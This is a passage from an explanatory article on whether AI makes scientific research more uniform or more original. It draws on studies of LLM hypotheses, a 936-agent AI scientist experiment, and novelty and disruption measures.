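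The researchers also looked for this bias in about 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts that stated a null result or expectation had been rising, but it fell after ChatGPT's release. AI rewriting does not seem to be the reason, because null statements remained when an LLM polished 100,000 older abstracts. But scientists may have moved to larger datasets, where effects are easier to detect, and nobody knows which papers involved AI.

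Over the same period, the average paper in each field moved away from its 2010 position faster, and papers in medicine began to cluster more closely. A field that uses reasoning models may narrow even if the models offer varied ideas, because scientists may do the narrowing themselves. The participants preferred familiar, probable hypotheses to novel ones. If an AI gives each of a hundred scientists ten varied ideas and they all choose the most familiar one, their projects will still be similar, and a more inventive model would make little difference.

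The participants knew the hypotheses came from AI, which may have made them more cautious. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue a hypothesis, no matter how good they thought it was.

### What 936 AI agents chose to study

People had less influence over the choice of ideas in an experiment led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a company that runs a site for discussing preprints. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 35 human laboratories set up 936 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The laboratories supplied computers, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Over twelve weeks the agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed each other's work.

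Two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with similar preprints by people, without seeing who had written them. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored about two points higher for rigour, and the human papers scored 0.39 points higher for novelty. The novelty gap is small, and the judges may not be good at recognising novelty. Bao and colleagues found that LLM judges rated LLM hypotheses as more novel than the human authors' own, so the AI judges in this comparison could have understated the human lead.

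The agents looked much less original in a second comparison, which covered papers on continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Of the 166 human papers, 90 percent introduced something new, such as a method, a phenomenon or a benchmark, compared with 20 percent of the agents' 125. In most of their papers, the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and proposed no solution. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) likewise reports that the agents introduced far fewer novel concepts.

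The human papers in that comparison had all been accepted by major conferences, which select for novelty, while the agents' papers had not gone through any selection. The agents may still be less original, but including rejected human papers would probably shrink the gap.

The agents often reported null results, and only 22.6 percent of their studies supported the main hypothesis. An LLM that seldom proposes a null result apparently still reports one when its experiment produces it. However, 68 percent of the abstracts with null results presented them as proof that no effect existed, even though a small experiment can easily miss a real effect.

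### Evidence that AI makes papers more original

Several large studies find that papers involving AI score higher than others on one of two measures of originality, novelty or disruption. Novelty scores are high when a paper combines earlier work in unusual ways. Disruption scores, which Lin and colleagues used to identify breakthroughs, measure how far a paper replaces the earlier work it draws on. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023) stresses that novelty and disruption are different concepts.

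*Artificial intelligence use and scientific innovation* (2026) found that papers that used AI terms and cited AI research more often tended to be more novel and more disruptive, especially in science and engineering. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely than others in their field and year to rank in the top tenth for unusual combinations. They were also more likely to introduce new terms, but by a smaller margin. *Artificial intelligence in science – Promises or perils for creativity?* (2025), a European Commission working paper on 80 fields from 2000 to 2022, concludes that AI generally makes science more creative.

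Yan and Ni studied about two million biomedical articles from 2021 to 2024 and compared papers by the same author in the same field. Papers with more LLM-like text were less disruptive in 2021 but more disruptive from 2023. If an author's LLM-like text rose from none to a fifth of a paper, the estimates imply a small gain in disruptiveness, about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. Papers with more LLM-like text also drew on a wider range of fields, but this link had weakened by nearly two-thirds by 2024.

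| Study | How it identifies AI use | Novelty | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | AI methods in titles and abstracts | Not measured by combinations | Lower |
| *Artificial intelligence use and scientific innovation* | AI terms and citations to AI research | Higher | Higher |
| *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* | AI adopted in the research | Higher | Not among its four main outcomes |
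| Yan and Ni | LLM-like text | Link with breadth of sources weakens | Higher since 2023 |

The studies disagree about disruption, perhaps because they count different papers as involving AI. A biologist who trains a neural network uses AI very differently from one who asks ChatGPT to tidy a paragraph. Yan and Ni also counted later citations for two years at most, which is a short time for one idea to displace another.

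It would also be unusual to find that AI raises both novelty and disruption. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) analysed 40.9 million articles from 1965 to 2020 and found that papers combining more distant ideas tended to be less disruptive, across disciplines, periods and team sizes. The same was true when the researchers compared two versions of one paper. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) argues from similar evidence that combining ideas and replacing them are different ways of making progress. A high novelty score is therefore weak evidence that AI is helping researchers overturn accepted theories.

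More importantly, papers can be original and still resemble each other. Suppose ten geologists each apply the same neural network to a different set of rocks. Few geologists combine geology with computer science, so all ten papers score well for novelty even though they share one idea. Hao and colleagues measured how papers differ from each other, while most of the favourable studies measured how each paper differs from earlier work. Both sets of findings could be right, just as every story in Doshi and Hauser's experiment could be better while the collection became less varied.

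The effect may also change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a theory by the economist Joshua Gans, in which AI fills gaps between things people already know. A weak system makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists stay there, but a sufficiently capable one fills wide gaps, which makes it worthwhile to start somewhere new. If Gans is right, the models of 2026 may have the opposite effect to the one found in evidence from the image-recognition programs of 2018.

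### Researchers were alike before AI

A fair test of AI has to compare it with how scientists already behave, and they were converging on similar work long before chatbots. In Hao and colleagues' data, citations were very unequal even among papers that did not use AI, with a Gini coefficient of 0.690 (0 means every paper received the same number of citations, and 1 means a single paper received them all). The coefficient for AI papers was 0.754, which is more unequal, but not drastically so. About three-quarters of the abstracts that Bao and colleagues examined contained no null statement, and most of those papers predated ChatGPT.

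Human researchers have reasons to conform. *Innovation by Displacement* argues that scientific incentives favour steady progress over work that would redefine a field. Azoulay and colleagues found that newcomers often avoided areas dominated by a star scientist until the star died. A young scientist might get a more adventurous suggestion from a reasoning model than from a supervisor who has worked on one problem for thirty years.

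But differences between people limit how alike their research becomes, and AI may lack that limit. Students in Kyoto and Toronto have supervisors with different interests, but they may use the same AI model. Co-authors also bring their own interests, and Matsui found that joint papers covered a wider range of subjects than solo ones.

### Keeping research varied

The simplest remedy is to use reasoning models, which matched human variety in Bao and colleagues' study. Instructions have been less successful. When the researchers encouraged LLM judges to give very high or very low scores, the scores barely spread out, so asking a model to reject weak ideas more boldly may not help much.

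Mixing models from different companies might help, although their errors are often similar. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a system called the Station, which starts with six agents, each with its own research role: one GPT-5.5, two Claude Opus 4.8 and three Gemini 3.1 Pro. For its first 20 turns, a new agent can read notes from earlier agents in its own line but can't see the others' work. It then joins the community.

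*Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) reports that the Station's agents, with no central coordinator, improved on earlier results in five mathematical problems. One is to find how many balls can touch another ball of the same size. The answer is 12 in three dimensions, and the agents found new arrangements of 604 in eleven dimensions. But these results don't show that variety was responsible. Testing that would require running six copies of one model on the same problems.

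The experiment with 936 agents gives better evidence for keeping researchers apart at first. In controlled trials, according to Maier, agents that could see each other's scores converged on whichever approach took an early lead instead of exploring. Hiding the scores for a while has no drawback, and it might preserve the kind of differences that helped the scientists in Li and colleagues' contest.

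Bao and colleagues trained a model on the scientists' ratings to try to improve the choice of ideas. In 69 percent of pairs of biology hypotheses, the model picked the one that experts considered more novel. For comparison, pairs of human reviewers agreed on which of two conference papers was better 61 percent of the time. Such a model could help a laboratory that has more hypotheses than it can test. But if every laboratory used it, they would all choose hypotheses according to the current taste of the same scientists.

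Rewards are harder to change. In the agents' community, studies with negative results were cited as often as others once they earned equal credit, but agents have no careers to protect. Evans and his colleagues want funders to pay for research in areas with little data, but nobody has yet tested this remedy. Each of the ten laboratories does best by following the recommendation, but a funder paying for all ten wants at least one to succeed and can offer nine of them money to try something else.
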